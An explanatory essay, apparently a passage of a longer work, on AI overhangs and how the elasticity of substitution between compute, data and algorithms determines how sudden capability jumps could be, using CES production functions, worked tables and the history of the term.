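# Whether AI overhangs depend on algorithms, compute and data being substitutes or complements

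## What an overhang is and what goes into an AI system

An AI overhang is a stock of one input to artificial intelligence, usually computing hardware, that adds little to what AI systems can do until another input catches up, and then adds a great deal in a short time. The idea matters to forecasters because it affects how suddenly powerful AI could arrive. If chips pile up for years while nobody knows how to use them well, one discovery can have the combined effect of all those years of chip-making. In policy debates, some people worried about AI have argued for fast progress because it keeps the stock of underused chips small. Both uses of the idea assume that more chips cannot substitute for the missing discovery. The size of any overhang depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is economists' measure of how far one input can replace another.

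Chess is a past example of an overhang. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an analysis from 2020, finds that Stockfish, a leading modern chess program, would play about as well as Deep Blue on a 486-DX4 running at 100 megahertz, a home-computer chip from 1994. Hardware good enough to beat Kasparov was therefore on sale three years before the match, but the software to do it on that chip did not yet exist. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means that the stronger player can expect about ten points out of eleven, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* rates Stockfish 8 at 3,400 under tournament conditions and still at about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop machine. The gap is about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

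That figure comes from hindsight. Programmers took about two decades after Deep Blue to develop Stockfish 8, and no single idea would have been enough to produce it in 1994. The hardware overhang was real, but it was not released all at once. Its size also depends on the program used to measure it. Chess programs built on neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than older programs do, so the overhang in 1994 was smaller for them.

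*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes the usual overhang scenario for AI in general. In this scenario, computing power keeps doubling according to Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip manufacture, while the algorithms for human-like general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. By the time somebody finds them, the world has enormous amounts of cheap computing power. The new system can copy itself across this hardware, and AIs soon outnumber humans.

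### Competing meanings of the term

The argument goes back at least to October 2010, when Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a talk at a conference in Munich. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an older forecast that hardware to match the human brain will become cheap and that human-level software will follow within a couple of decades. Shulman and Sandberg doubted the second part. In a summary posted the day after the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg argued that software progress depends on insights and experiments that have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten.

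Sandberg's talk then described two cases. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford, with hardly any computing power left for a second copy, and the supply of new chips will determine how fast later developments come. If software is what holds AI back, hardware will already be more powerful than the first system needs, so its makers can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger ones. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". He concluded that human-level AI would come either early and fairly gradually or late and sharply, and that a late but smooth arrival was hard to defend. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) argues similarly that available computing power grows with every year that the algorithm is missing, so the first AI will probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude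 faster than it needs.

In the 2010 talk, Sandberg could only judge roughly how far hardware could make up for weak software. He granted that better machines had brought large gains in chess, text processing and computer vision. But he also pointed out that a billionfold rise in hardware capacity since 1970, along with a twentyfold rise in the number of people in computer science, had not made machines more intelligent to anything like the same degree. This was a fair reading of the field at the time, before extra computing power began to improve neural networks' performance fairly regularly.

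In these early texts, an overhang is about running AI systems. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. Many such systems would then probably appear almost as soon as the first. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), devrandom prefers this definition because it matches the original use.

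Another usage concerns building a system, where an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly make their largest training runs larger. Jones used the term in a similar sense in *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, written in July 2020, soon after OpenAI published its language model GPT-3. He described an overhang as a state in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but have not because no one has realised it is possible. He feared that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, with timelines measured in months. Nine months later, no company had announced a training run near that size. Jones may well have been right that the money and chips existed, but using them to train one model took longer than he expected, and there is no jump if the gap takes years to close.

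The remaining usage concerns the period after the first human-level system is built, presumably with inefficient algorithms. The overhang is then the gap between what that system can do and what a better design could do with the same amount of training. The system itself might help to close this gap. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, uses the term in a similar way, to describe new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. It cites a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to which a benchmark problem in production planning became 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Forethought's *Will AI R&D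 Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether AI systems could make such algorithmic gains in much less than fifteen years. It argues that once AI automates AI research, each improvement may speed up the next by enough to outweigh diminishing returns.

The same laboratory can have an overhang in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a laboratory owns 100,000 chips and cannot get more this year. It trains a model on all of them for three months, and each copy of the finished model needs only a handful of chips to run. There is no overhang in the training sense, because the laboratory has no more chips with which to make the run larger. The overhang in the running sense is very large, because almost every chip is free to run copies once training ends. Whether there is room for better algorithms is unknown until somebody looks for them. Suppose instead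 that the laboratory trains on only 1,000 of its chips and produces a system that needs 50,000 chips to run. It then has a large overhang in the training sense, because it could immediately make the run a hundred times larger, but little in the running sense, because it has only enough chips for two copies.

The difference has mattered in a real dispute. One case for advancing AI as fast as possible holds that the best systems will then always need most of the world's hardware, so that no breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the argument in 2023. If Anyone Builds It, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, replies on the companion website to a book against building superintelligent machines. Part of the reply is that the scarce thing may be computing power for building AIs, in which case the end of each training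 run leaves a large amount of hardware idle and ready to run copies. Fast progress can keep the overhang in the training sense near zero and do nothing about the overhang in the running sense. (The same page also remarks that Altman went on to build dramatically more computing hardware, which fits badly with a wish to keep the stock small.)

In all these usages, one thing is plentiful, another is scarce, and supplying the scarce one would quickly change a lot. An overhang is therefore the gap between the capability developers have now and the capability they could quickly reach if someone supplied one scarce input. The gain may be more copies, a larger model or a better design. The word "quickly" matters because, with perfect algorithms, a very small computer might be enough for human-level AI. We therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that enough hardware already exists unless we also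 specify which algorithms are within reach. By the same test, the chess computers of 1994 held a smaller overhang than the factor of 100 to 1,000 suggests.

### The inputs

Developers make a modern AI system by training a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. They show it examples and change the numbers little by little to reduce its errors. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. For a large language model, that number has more than twenty digits.

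The data are the examples, which can be text, images, computer code, recordings, or exercises generated by other programs. The algorithms are the methods, including the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its numbers, and the procedure for choosing and ordering the examples. Unlike a chip, an algorithm is a piece of knowledge, so once somebody has found it, a laboratory can use it on every machine it owns at no further cost.

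Algorithms come from research, which takes both labour and computing power. Research labour is the work of devising and testing new methods, and AI systems now do a growing part of it. Experimental compute is the computing power that a laboratory uses for those tests rather than for the final training of a model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models AI research as the joint product of these two inputs. Both affect the finished model indirectly, by determining how good the algorithms are when training begins.

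The same chip can be used for training, experiments or running finished models, and laboratories move chips between these uses. Calling compute "plentiful" is therefore ambiguous unless the use is specified. A company can have ample hardware for running its models and far too little for the experiments its researchers want to run.

### From inputs to loss, and from loss to abilities

Production happens in two steps. Training compute, data and algorithms first yield a certain loss, which is the model's average prediction error. A language model reads a text piece by piece and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If it gave the piece that really came next a probability p, its loss on that piece is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of one eighth costs 3. Over a text of T pieces the loss is the average

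L = −(1/T) × (log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_T).

Training lowers the loss L but cannot bring it to zero, because nobody can predict a text completely, however much they know. In later stages of training, developers often use a reward instead, for example for a program that passes its tests. The same scheme applies, with the reward in place of the loss.

Nobody buys a low loss for its own sake, though. Users want working code, a sound translation or a correct proof, and the second step leads from the loss to such abilities. With C for training compute, D for data and A for the quality of the algorithms, the two steps are

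L = f(C, D, A), and ability = g(L).

A sudden gain in abilities can come from either f or g. In f, a shortage of one input may keep the loss high until that input becomes plentiful. The loss may also fall smoothly and pass a level at which some task goes from impossible to easy, in which case the sudden gain comes from g. Someone who observes only the abilities cannot tell which of these happened.

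### Where a stock can build up

The usual term is "hardware overhang", but any input can run ahead of the others. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the speed of progress as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, describes where Bostrom expected that difficulty to be low. A project might grow by orders of magnitude simply by buying more hardware. A capable system might quickly read the whole internet, so existing text is a stock of data. The last missing insight might also arrive when everything else is ready.

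The stock can also consist of algorithms, with chips as the scarce input. AI Impacts describes this as the alternative to a hardware overhang. Someone writes the software while the machines to run it are still expensive, so the first powerful AI is costly and stays rare. An algorithm overhang probably tends to end more slowly than a hardware overhang of the same size, because factories produce chips in batches and each batch reduces the overhang only a little. A missing insight can arrive in a day and spread to every computer at once.

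One participant in the discussion under the reading guide doubted that such stocks would still be there when they were needed. The participant expected a machine that reads very fast to have read most of the internet before it reached human level. They had the same doubt about hardware, since it is cheap and can partly replace good software, so developers would already be using a lot of it. The objection has held up well for data. Laboratories trained language models on a large part of the public web while those models were still far below human level at most things.

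Another participant suggested in response that systems below a certain level might be unable to read at all, or that the right algorithm might differ so much from its predecessors that large amounts of hardware are useless until somebody has it. The same participant admitted that this shifts the burden of proof, because one then has to explain why the usefulness of the stock would change so abruptly. The two disagree about whether more of one input can make up for a lack of another. If extra hardware or text makes up for poor algorithms, developers use it all along and little is left to release. If it doesn't, it lies idle and keeps growing. The same question applies to each pair of inputs.

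## How economists measure whether inputs can replace each other

Since the 1930s, economists have studied how far one input can replace another, mostly for machines and workers. They start from an isoquant, a curve that joins all the combinations of two inputs, a and b, that yield the same output. Suppose output is the square root of the product of a and b. Ten units of each input give an output of 10, and so do 20 units of a with 5 of b, or 40 of a with 2.5 of b. A producer who moves along this curve gives up some b for each extra unit of a.

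The marginal rate of substitution is the amount of b that one more unit of a can replace. It equals the marginal product of a (the output that a little more a would add) divided by the marginal product of b. In the example, the rate is 1 at ten units of each. At 20 units of a and 5 of b, the ratio of a to b has quadrupled and the rate has fallen to 1/4, because a is now abundant and b is scarce.

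The elasticity of substitution, σ, compares these two changes. With MPa and MPb for the marginal products, and with output held constant,

σ = d ln(a/b) / d ln(MPb/MPa).

In the example, the two changes are equally large, so σ is 1. If the rate had fallen to 1/16, σ would be 1/2, because ln 4 is half of ln 16. If it had fallen only to 1/2, σ would be 2. A low σ means that an input quickly becomes a worse substitute for the other as it becomes more abundant.

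John Hicks introduced the measure in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) to work out how a change in the ratio of labour to capital affects the division of income between workers and owners of capital. New School's *The Elasticity of Substitution* credits Joan Robinson with finding it independently in 1933. According to Stern's *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity* (2008), economists began to treat σ as a general measure of substitutability only in 1934, when Hicks and R. G. D. Allen applied it to consumer goods.

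### The CES function

In general, σ can change from one point on a curve to the next. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced a function in 1961 for which it is the same everywhere, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) treats it as a case of several people making the same discovery at about the same time. In its simplest form it is

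y = [θa^ρ + (1 − θ)b^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here y is output and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of input a. A σ of 1/2 gives ρ = −1, and a σ of 2 gives ρ = 1/2. The function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output.

At σ = 0 the function becomes y = min(a, b), known as fixed proportions. For example, a company with thirty buses and twenty drivers can run only twenty buses at a time, and a thirty-first bus would not increase that number.

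At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula would require dividing by zero, but as ρ approaches zero the formula approaches y = a^θ × b^(1−θ). This is the Cobb-Douglas function, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas fitted to American data in 1928. The area of a rectangle works the same way, because doubling the length always makes up for halving the width, however narrow the rectangle already is.

When σ is infinite, ρ is 1 and output is a weighted sum of the inputs: y = θa + (1 − θ)b. For example, if two wells fill the same tank, a litre from one replaces a litre from the other no matter how much either has already supplied.

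### When output has a ceiling

Now keep b fixed and let a grow without limit. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, and a^ρ shrinks towards zero as a grows. Only the term with b remains, and output approaches

y = (1 − θ)^(1/ρ) × b.

No amount of a can raise output above a certain finite multiple of b. CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale* illustrates such a limit with Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*, in which one factory worker can tend only so many machines.

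If σ is above 1, then ρ is positive, a^ρ grows with a, and output grows without limit. Output also grows without limit when σ is exactly 1, since a^θ has no upper bound, but it can grow very slowly. Cobb and Douglas gave capital an exponent of about 0.25, so ten thousand times as much capital with the same labour would produce only ten times the output. A company that doubled its machines would produce about 19 percent more, and might well think it was approaching a limit.

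When σ is only slightly below 1, the ceiling on output can be too high to matter, so in practice the result is hardly different from σ = 1. If both inputs have equal weight and start out equal, a σ of 0.5 puts the ceiling at twice the starting output, and a ninefold increase in a is enough to reach 90 percent of it. With σ = 0.8, the ceiling is 16 times the starting output, and reaching half of it takes about 780 times as much a. With σ = 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting output, and reaching half of it takes about seven billion times as much a.

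Input b can be indispensable without putting a ceiling on output. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output is zero without any b, but with even a tiny amount of b, output grows without limit as a grows. Either input can produce something by itself only when σ is above 1.

### Two meanings of "complements"

People often call two inputs complements because more of one makes the other more productive. Economists call such inputs q-complements, a name that Stern traces to Hicks. This condition is much weaker than σ below 1, since q-complements can still be easy to substitute for each other. With two inputs and constant returns, increasing a raises the marginal product of b at every finite σ and never lowers it.

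The reason is a matter of accounting. Under constant returns, if every unit of each input earns its marginal product, the payments add up exactly to total output. Suppose a little more a arrives. The new units earn roughly what they add to output. Because a is now more abundant, its marginal product has fallen, and the units of a that were there before earn less. What they lose must go to b. Hicks used this argument in 1932 to show that an increase in one factor always raises the total income of all the others together. With b fixed, a larger income for b means a higher marginal product. Under constant returns, the exact effect of one more unit of a on the marginal product of b is

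MPa × MPb / (σ × y),

which is positive unless σ is infinite.

With σ = 2 and equal weights, the CES function is y = (√a + √b)²/4, and the marginal product of b is (1 + √(a/b))/4. The marginal product of b rises as a increases, even though a substitutes very well for b. The table compares this case with σ = 1/2, where y = 2ab/(a + b), holding b at 1 in every row.

| σ | a | Output | Marginal product of b | Share of output earned by b |
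|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 80% |
| 1/2 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 2 | 100 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |

At a = 100, the marginal product of b is higher with σ = 2 than with σ = 1/2. An observer who knew only that chips had made researchers more productive could not tell which case applied. The shares in the last column distinguish the two cases. *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth* (de La Grandville and Solow, 2016) gives the standard result that the faster-growing of two inputs gains income share if σ is above 1 and loses it if σ is below 1. The share of b is also the percentage by which output rises when b rises by one percent, so it helps in estimating how much a sudden supply of b would add to output.

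Without constant returns, more a can lower the marginal product of b. For example, if output is the square root of the CES function, doubling both inputs raises output by only 41 percent, and more a lowers the marginal product of b whenever σ is above 2. Taking the square root renumbers the curves of equal output but doesn't change their shape, so σ stays the same. Whether two inputs are q-complements therefore depends on the scale used to measure output. Hicks and Allen wanted to drop the idea for consumer goods because satisfaction has no natural unit. The ability of an AI system has no natural unit either, so σ is the safer guide.

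The height of the ceiling depends on the scale used to measure output. A test score, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent whatever σ is. On any scale, though, increasing a alone can raise output as high as increasing both a and b could if σ is 1 or more, but not if σ is below 1.

### Three or more inputs

With three inputs there is no longer a single σ. When one input replaces another, the third can stay the same or change too, and the value of σ depends on which happens. The economist A. C. Pigou recognized part of this problem in 1934, pointing out that the ratio of two inputs can respond differently to a change in one input's price than to a change in the other's. Stern found no citations of Pigou's paper between 1954 and 2008, and others had to rediscover the point.

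Economists mostly measure substitution between pairs of inputs. The Allen elasticity is the percentage change in purchases of one input when the price of a second input rises by one percent and output stays constant, divided by the second input's share of total cost. The Morishima elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when one of their prices changes by one percent and output and all other prices stay constant. It can have two values for the same pair, depending on which price changes.

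The Allen elasticity has long been more common than the Morishima elasticity. Blackorby and Russell (1989), in *Will the Real Elasticity of Substitution Please Stand Up?*, objected that the Allen elasticity is not a natural extension of Hicks's measure. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (2007), in *The Morishima Gross Elasticity of Substitution*, give a version of their counterexample. Production needs input 1 and a bundle of inputs 2 and 3 in fixed proportions. Within the bundle, inputs 2 and 3 combine as in the Cobb-Douglas function, so any sensible measure of substitution between them should equal 1. The Morishima elasticity does, but the Allen elasticity equals 1 plus the price of input 1 divided by the cost of one unit of the bundle. It is 2 if input 1 and the bundle cost the same, and 10 if input 1 costs nine times as much, although the price of input 1 doesn't affect how easily inputs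 2 and 3 replace each other.

The counterexample shows that the Allen elasticity does not measure how easily two inputs replace each other. But Stern doubts that any single measure should be called the real elasticity. He distinguishes ten and calculates them all for a well-known set of data on capital, labour, energy and materials. Capital and energy are complements by the Allen elasticity, meaning that higher energy prices reduce the use of capital. The direct elasticity, which holds the quantities of all other inputs constant, gives a σ of about 0.28, so the two can replace each other to a limited degree. The direct elasticity seems the closest match for a stock of chips that grows while everything else stays the same.

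Another way to handle several inputs is to put one CES function inside another. Suppose a and b combine into an intermediate product m with σ = 2, and m then combines with a third input c with σ = 1/2:

m = (√a + √b)²/4 and y = 2cm/(c + m).

If a grows without limit while b and c stay fixed, m also grows without limit, but y never exceeds 2c. Easy substitution between a and b does not remove this limit, because c becomes the scarce input. If we swap the two elasticities, the limit applies one step earlier, because m can never exceed 2b. An input that enters at only one place can therefore raise output without limit only if σ is at least 1 at every level between it and the final output.

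These nested functions are convenient, but economists who use them have to decide which inputs to group together. The example assumes that the rate at which a replaces b does not depend on c. For AI, the grouping is not obvious because compute is used for both experiments and training.

### Time, scale and the range of the data

Substitution usually becomes easier with time. Imagine a workshop that can choose among many techniques, each of which needs a fixed number of machines per worker. A technique with t machines per worker produces √t units per worker. Ten workers with ten machines use the one-machine technique and produce 10 units. If the owner buys 990 more machines, output stays at 10 at first because the current technique can't use them, so σ is 0. Once the workshop reorganises around 100 machines per worker, the same ten workers produce 100 units. If the workshop always uses the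 best technique for its inputs, output is √(machines × workers), so in the long run σ is 1. The workshop has a real stock of idle machines until it reorganises, even though output has no permanent ceiling.

An estimate of σ may also hold only at the scale where it was measured. For some production functions, including the CES function, all curves of equal output are scaled copies of one another, so scale does not affect σ. Real production may not follow this pattern. For example, a few people with spades can replace a digger in a small garden, but hardly on a motorway tunnel site.

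Even at a given scale, σ can vary with the ratio of the inputs. *A Production Function with Variable Elasticity of Factor Substitution* (Chilarescu, 2019) cites a 1965 comparison of several countries in which σ first rose above 1 and then fell below it as capital grew faster than labour. Chilarescu's own estimate of σ for the United States rises with capital per worker, but only towards a limit of about 0.78. Whether output has a ceiling depends on σ when one input is far more plentiful than the other, and there is usually little data on such cases.

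A good fit to past data does not establish how easily inputs can replace each other. In the figures that Cobb and Douglas used, labour grew by about 2.5 percent a year, capital by 6.5 percent and output by 3.6 percent. *Deriving Production Functions in Economics Through Data-Driven Dynamical Systems* (Smirnov, 2025) shows that steady growth of this kind automatically produces a Cobb-Douglas function with constant returns, as long as output grows faster than one input and more slowly than the other. The close fit that Cobb and Douglas found in 1928 was therefore weak evidence that the elasticity of substitution, σ, was 1. Better evidence comes from cases where the ratio of the inputs changed for an outside reason, or from experiments that vary each input separately.

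## How the elasticity sets the size of a jump

The claim that overhangs depend on substitution comes from a short LessWrong post by NathanBarnard (GreaterWrong, 2022). Barnard argues that making one input cheaper creates an overhang if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, so the idea of an overhang makes sense for complements and hardly at all for substitutes. Barnard wanted to know whether policy could steer AI towards progress through more computing power instead of better algorithms, since relying on computing power seemed likely to involve fewer developers and give more warning.

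Barnard's post reasons from two extremes, fixed proportions (with workers and sewing machines as the example) and a simple sum, a + b. Under fixed proportions, improving one input creates an overhang in that input, but Barnard mistakenly places the overhang in the other one. Suppose output is min(a, b), both inputs stand at 1, and each unit of a becomes twice as productive. Output stays at 1, and half of a's new capacity lies idle until b doubles too. With that corrected, the argument holds for σ = 0. Barnard did not calculate what happens between the two extremes, where most real inputs presumably lie.

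### A hundredfold stock

In a CES function with equal weights (θ = 0.5) and one unit of each input, output starts at 1 whatever σ is. Suppose input a, say hardware, grows to 100 while input b, say algorithms, stays at 1, and then b also grows to 100. Because the function has constant returns to scale, output ends at 100 in every case. The elasticity affects only how much of this hundredfold gain comes while a is growing and how much comes while b is growing.

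The table gives output when a is at 100 and b is still at 1, and the jump when b also rises to 100, which is 100 divided by that output. A hundredfold rise is about 6.6 doublings, and the last column shows the share of those doublings that occurs only when b rises.

| σ | Output before b arrives | Jump when b arrives | Share of doublings that waits for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 times | 100% |
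| 1/2 | 1.98 | 50.5 times | 85% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 times | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 3.3 times | 26% |
| infinite | 50.5 | 1.98 times | 15% |

The rows for σ = 1/2 and infinite σ contain the same two numbers in reverse order. With equal weights, every elasticity above 1 has a counterpart between 1/2 and 1 with the early and late gains swapped. For σ = 2, the counterpart is 2/3.

The same calculation works for a stock of any size. If a is r times as large as b, and b then catches up, output rises by the factor

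J = [θ + (1 − θ) × r^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is below 1 and the stock is already large, doubling the stock roughly doubles the jump. At σ = 1 the formula becomes J = r^(1−θ), so with equal weights, quadrupling the stock doubles the jump. When σ is above 1, the jump cannot exceed θ^(−1/ρ), however large the stock. With equal weights that limit is 4 at σ = 2, so better algorithms would raise output less than fourfold even if a developer had accumulated a million times as much hardware. The limit is 2 when σ is infinite. These results support Barnard's claim, at least for very large stocks and elasticities well away from 1.

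### Gains now and gains later

Suppose that b has not yet arrived, so a is at 100 and b at 1, and that one of the two now doubles.

| σ | Gain in output if a doubles | Gain in output if b doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 89% | 8% |
| infinite | 99% | 1% |

A cheap input raises output at once if it is a substitute for the scarce input, but if it is a complement, most of the gain comes only when the scarce input arrives. At σ = 1/2, doubling the hardware before b arrives would add only half a percent to output, and somebody who tested this might well conclude that hardware had stopped mattering. Yet the hardware makes a great difference once b arrives, because output then rises to 100, when it would have risen only to 1.98 if a had stayed at 1.

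When the two inputs are roughly in balance, σ is hard to infer from output. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives an example in which technology and human skill have equal weight and an upgrade makes the technology twice as effective. With σ = 5, output rises from 10 to about 14.8. With σ = 1/2, the same upgrade would raise it to 13.3. Other influences on output could easily hide the difference between a 48 percent gain and a 33 percent gain. Data from a period when the inputs grew together are therefore a poor guide to what happens after one has grown a hundredfold more than the other.

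The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate the most that abundance in one part of production can bring by itself. They imagine that machines become infinitely productive at some set of tasks while everything else stays the same. If those tasks earn a share s of total income beforehand, and σ is below 1, output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

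With s = 1/2 and σ = 1/2, the factor is 2. This is the upper limit, and the hundredfold stock in the example almost reaches it, at 1.98. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so at σ = 1/2 infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of output. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by 14 percent at σ = 1/4 and 50 percent at σ = 1/2, and would more than triple output at σ = 3/4. These are limits on the immediate gain, because the calculation assumes that firms do not use the machines for any further tasks.

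In its discussion of AI research, Forethought calls this kind of complementarity a hard bottleneck. The bottleneck keeps the gain small while an input is scarce, and for the same reason the gain is large once somebody supplies that input.

Jones and Tonetti also find a possible sign of stored gains in American income data. The share of income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent although computing power kept multiplying. The fall fits a σ below 1, where an input's share shrinks as the input becomes more plentiful. The earlier rise fits less well, so the share probably responds to other things too, such as new uses for computers. The figures cover the whole economy, so they cannot establish how far chips can replace algorithms inside an AI laboratory.

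### What changes at σ = 1

The size of the jump changes smoothly as σ passes 1. With a hundredfold stock and equal weights, the jump is 13.4 times at σ = 0.9, 10 times at σ = 1 and 7.9 times at σ = 1.1. Few economists could measure σ precisely enough to tell these cases apart. With a millionfold stock, the jumps are about 11,300 times, 1,000 times and 130 times, so the exact value of σ matters much more when the imbalance is extreme.

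*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes the borderline value, σ = 1, between compute and scientists, in a model where the stock of compute grows faster than the number of scientists. The two inputs are therefore not complements in the sense of σ below 1. With equal weights, however, a sudden hundredfold increase in scientific labour would multiply research output by ten.

The table shows whether the stock of compute contributes to that tenfold jump by comparing the arrival of b when a is at 100 with its arrival when a is still at 1. It gives each jump both as a multiple of output and in units of output.

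| σ | Jump with the stock | Jump without it | Units added with the stock | Units added without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times | none | 99 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 50.5 times | 1.98 times | 98 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times | 90 | 9 |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 30.25 times | 70 | 29 |
| infinite | 1.98 times | 50.5 times | 49.5 | 49.5 |

Measured as a multiple of output, the jump is larger with the stock than without it if σ is below 1, the same if σ is 1, and smaller if σ is above 1. It is smaller above 1 because a already produces much of the output that b could have added. These effects hold for every CES function, whatever its weights, so Barnard's threshold of 1 is exactly right in percentage terms.

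At every finite σ, b adds more units of output with the stock than without it. At σ = 2, b adds 70 units with the stock and only 29 without it, even though the two inputs are good substitutes. b adds the same amount with or without the stock only when σ is infinite, as in Barnard's example of a + b.

Barnard's post conflates these two tests. Its stated threshold is a σ below 1, but it also describes complements as inputs that raise each other's returns, which only makes them q-complements. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, also uses "complements" in both senses, but reserves "gross complements" for a σ below 1.

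Which of the two tests to use depends on what output measures and what question is being asked. If output is the number of AI workers a company can run, 70 million more of them matter a great deal even if the company already had 30 million. The multiple is probably the better guide to how abrupt a change will look compared with what came before. Even a smooth rise in output can look abrupt if some ability appears only above a certain level.

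A third input can change the result of both tests. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models labour and AI capital as substitutes with σ = 2, and then combines the two with physical capital. More AI capital raises the marginal product of labour, and so the wage, only if the elasticity at that second step is above roughly two thirds. That threshold is 2 times physical capital's share of income, which is about a third in the model. Below it, more AI capital lowers the marginal product of labour, because people and AI systems compete for the same scarce buildings and machines. By analogy, a large stock of chips could make additional researchers less valuable if both depended on something scarce, such as suitable data.

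### Which input arrives, how much of it and how fast

The tables so far give both inputs the same weight. With unequal weights, a pair of substitutes can produce a larger jump than a pair of complements. If σ is 2 but the abundant input has a weight of only 0.1, the hundredfold stock raises output to just 3.6, and the arrival of b then multiplies it by about 28. If σ is 1/2 and the abundant input has a weight of 0.9, the stock raises output to 9.2, and b then multiplies it by only about 11. Predicting a jump therefore requires some idea of how much each input contributes, as well as an estimate of σ.

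The scarce input may also increase only partway. If b rises from 1 to 10 while a stays at 100, output at σ = 1/2 rises about ninefold, from 1.98 to 18.2. Raising b to 100 would multiply output by a further 5.5. At σ = 2, the same rise in b from 1 to 10 increases output by only 43 percent. At σ = 1/2, with a at 100, output cannot exceed 200 however much b increases, because a becomes the scarce input.

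How sudden the gain is depends on how quickly b arrives. Suppose a grows a hundredfold over ten years, and b then does the same over the next ten. At σ = 1/2, output grows by an average of 7 percent a year in the first decade and 48 percent a year in the second. At σ = 1 it grows by 26 percent a year throughout, and at σ = 2 by 41 percent and then 13 percent. Growth of 48 percent a year is very fast, but people would have years to notice and respond. If b arrived within a month, the same fiftyfold gain at σ = 1/2 would come within that month. The twenty years of software progress after Deep Blue were closer to the slow case.

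If b never catches up, the stock keeps growing. Trammell and Korinek note that when strongly complementary inputs grow at different rates, output growth eventually falls to the rate of the slowest input. Output can therefore grow slowly while the overhang is very large and still growing.

American economic history seems to offer a large-scale case of slow release. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Better machines alone would have achieved little, because people would still have had to do the other tasks. The estimate is uncertain. The January version put the loss at 134 percent, more than all the growth that took place, and both versions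 rely on ChatGPT to judge what share of tasks machines did in each year.

In that history, firms automated tasks gradually, and Jones and Tonetti explain why this caused no jumps. In their model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gains come afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. A jump requires an obstacle that keeps people doing a task long after machines could have done it more cheaply. In AI, a missing algorithm could be such an obstacle, since hardware may improve for years before anyone finds the method that puts it to use.

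Substitutes can also bring sudden jumps if the supply of one input rises suddenly. Suppose a rises from 1 to 100 overnight while b stays at 1. Output rises thirtyfold at σ = 2 and fiftyfold when σ is infinite, even though there was no unused stock of either input beforehand. At σ = 1/2 it only about doubles. A fiftyfold jump is therefore not enough to show that the inputs are complements. An observer would also need to know whether a large stock of one input already existed and how little it had been adding to output. Keeping stocks small would not prevent a jump caused by a sudden supply of a good substitute.

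The elasticity can also change. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which AI makes capital a good substitute for labour. Before that change, a shortage of workers limits how much extra capital can raise output, but afterwards adding capital is enough to keep output growing. In the example with a at 100 and b at 1, a discovery that raised σ from 1/2 to 2 would lift output from 1.98 to 30.25, about fifteenfold, without any increase in b. For AI, such a discovery might be a way to turn computing power into useful training examples, so that chips could replace scarce human text. The factor of fifteen assumes that the old and new methods produce the same output from one unit of each input. If the new method produced less, the jump would be smaller.

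## What developers buy when one input becomes cheap

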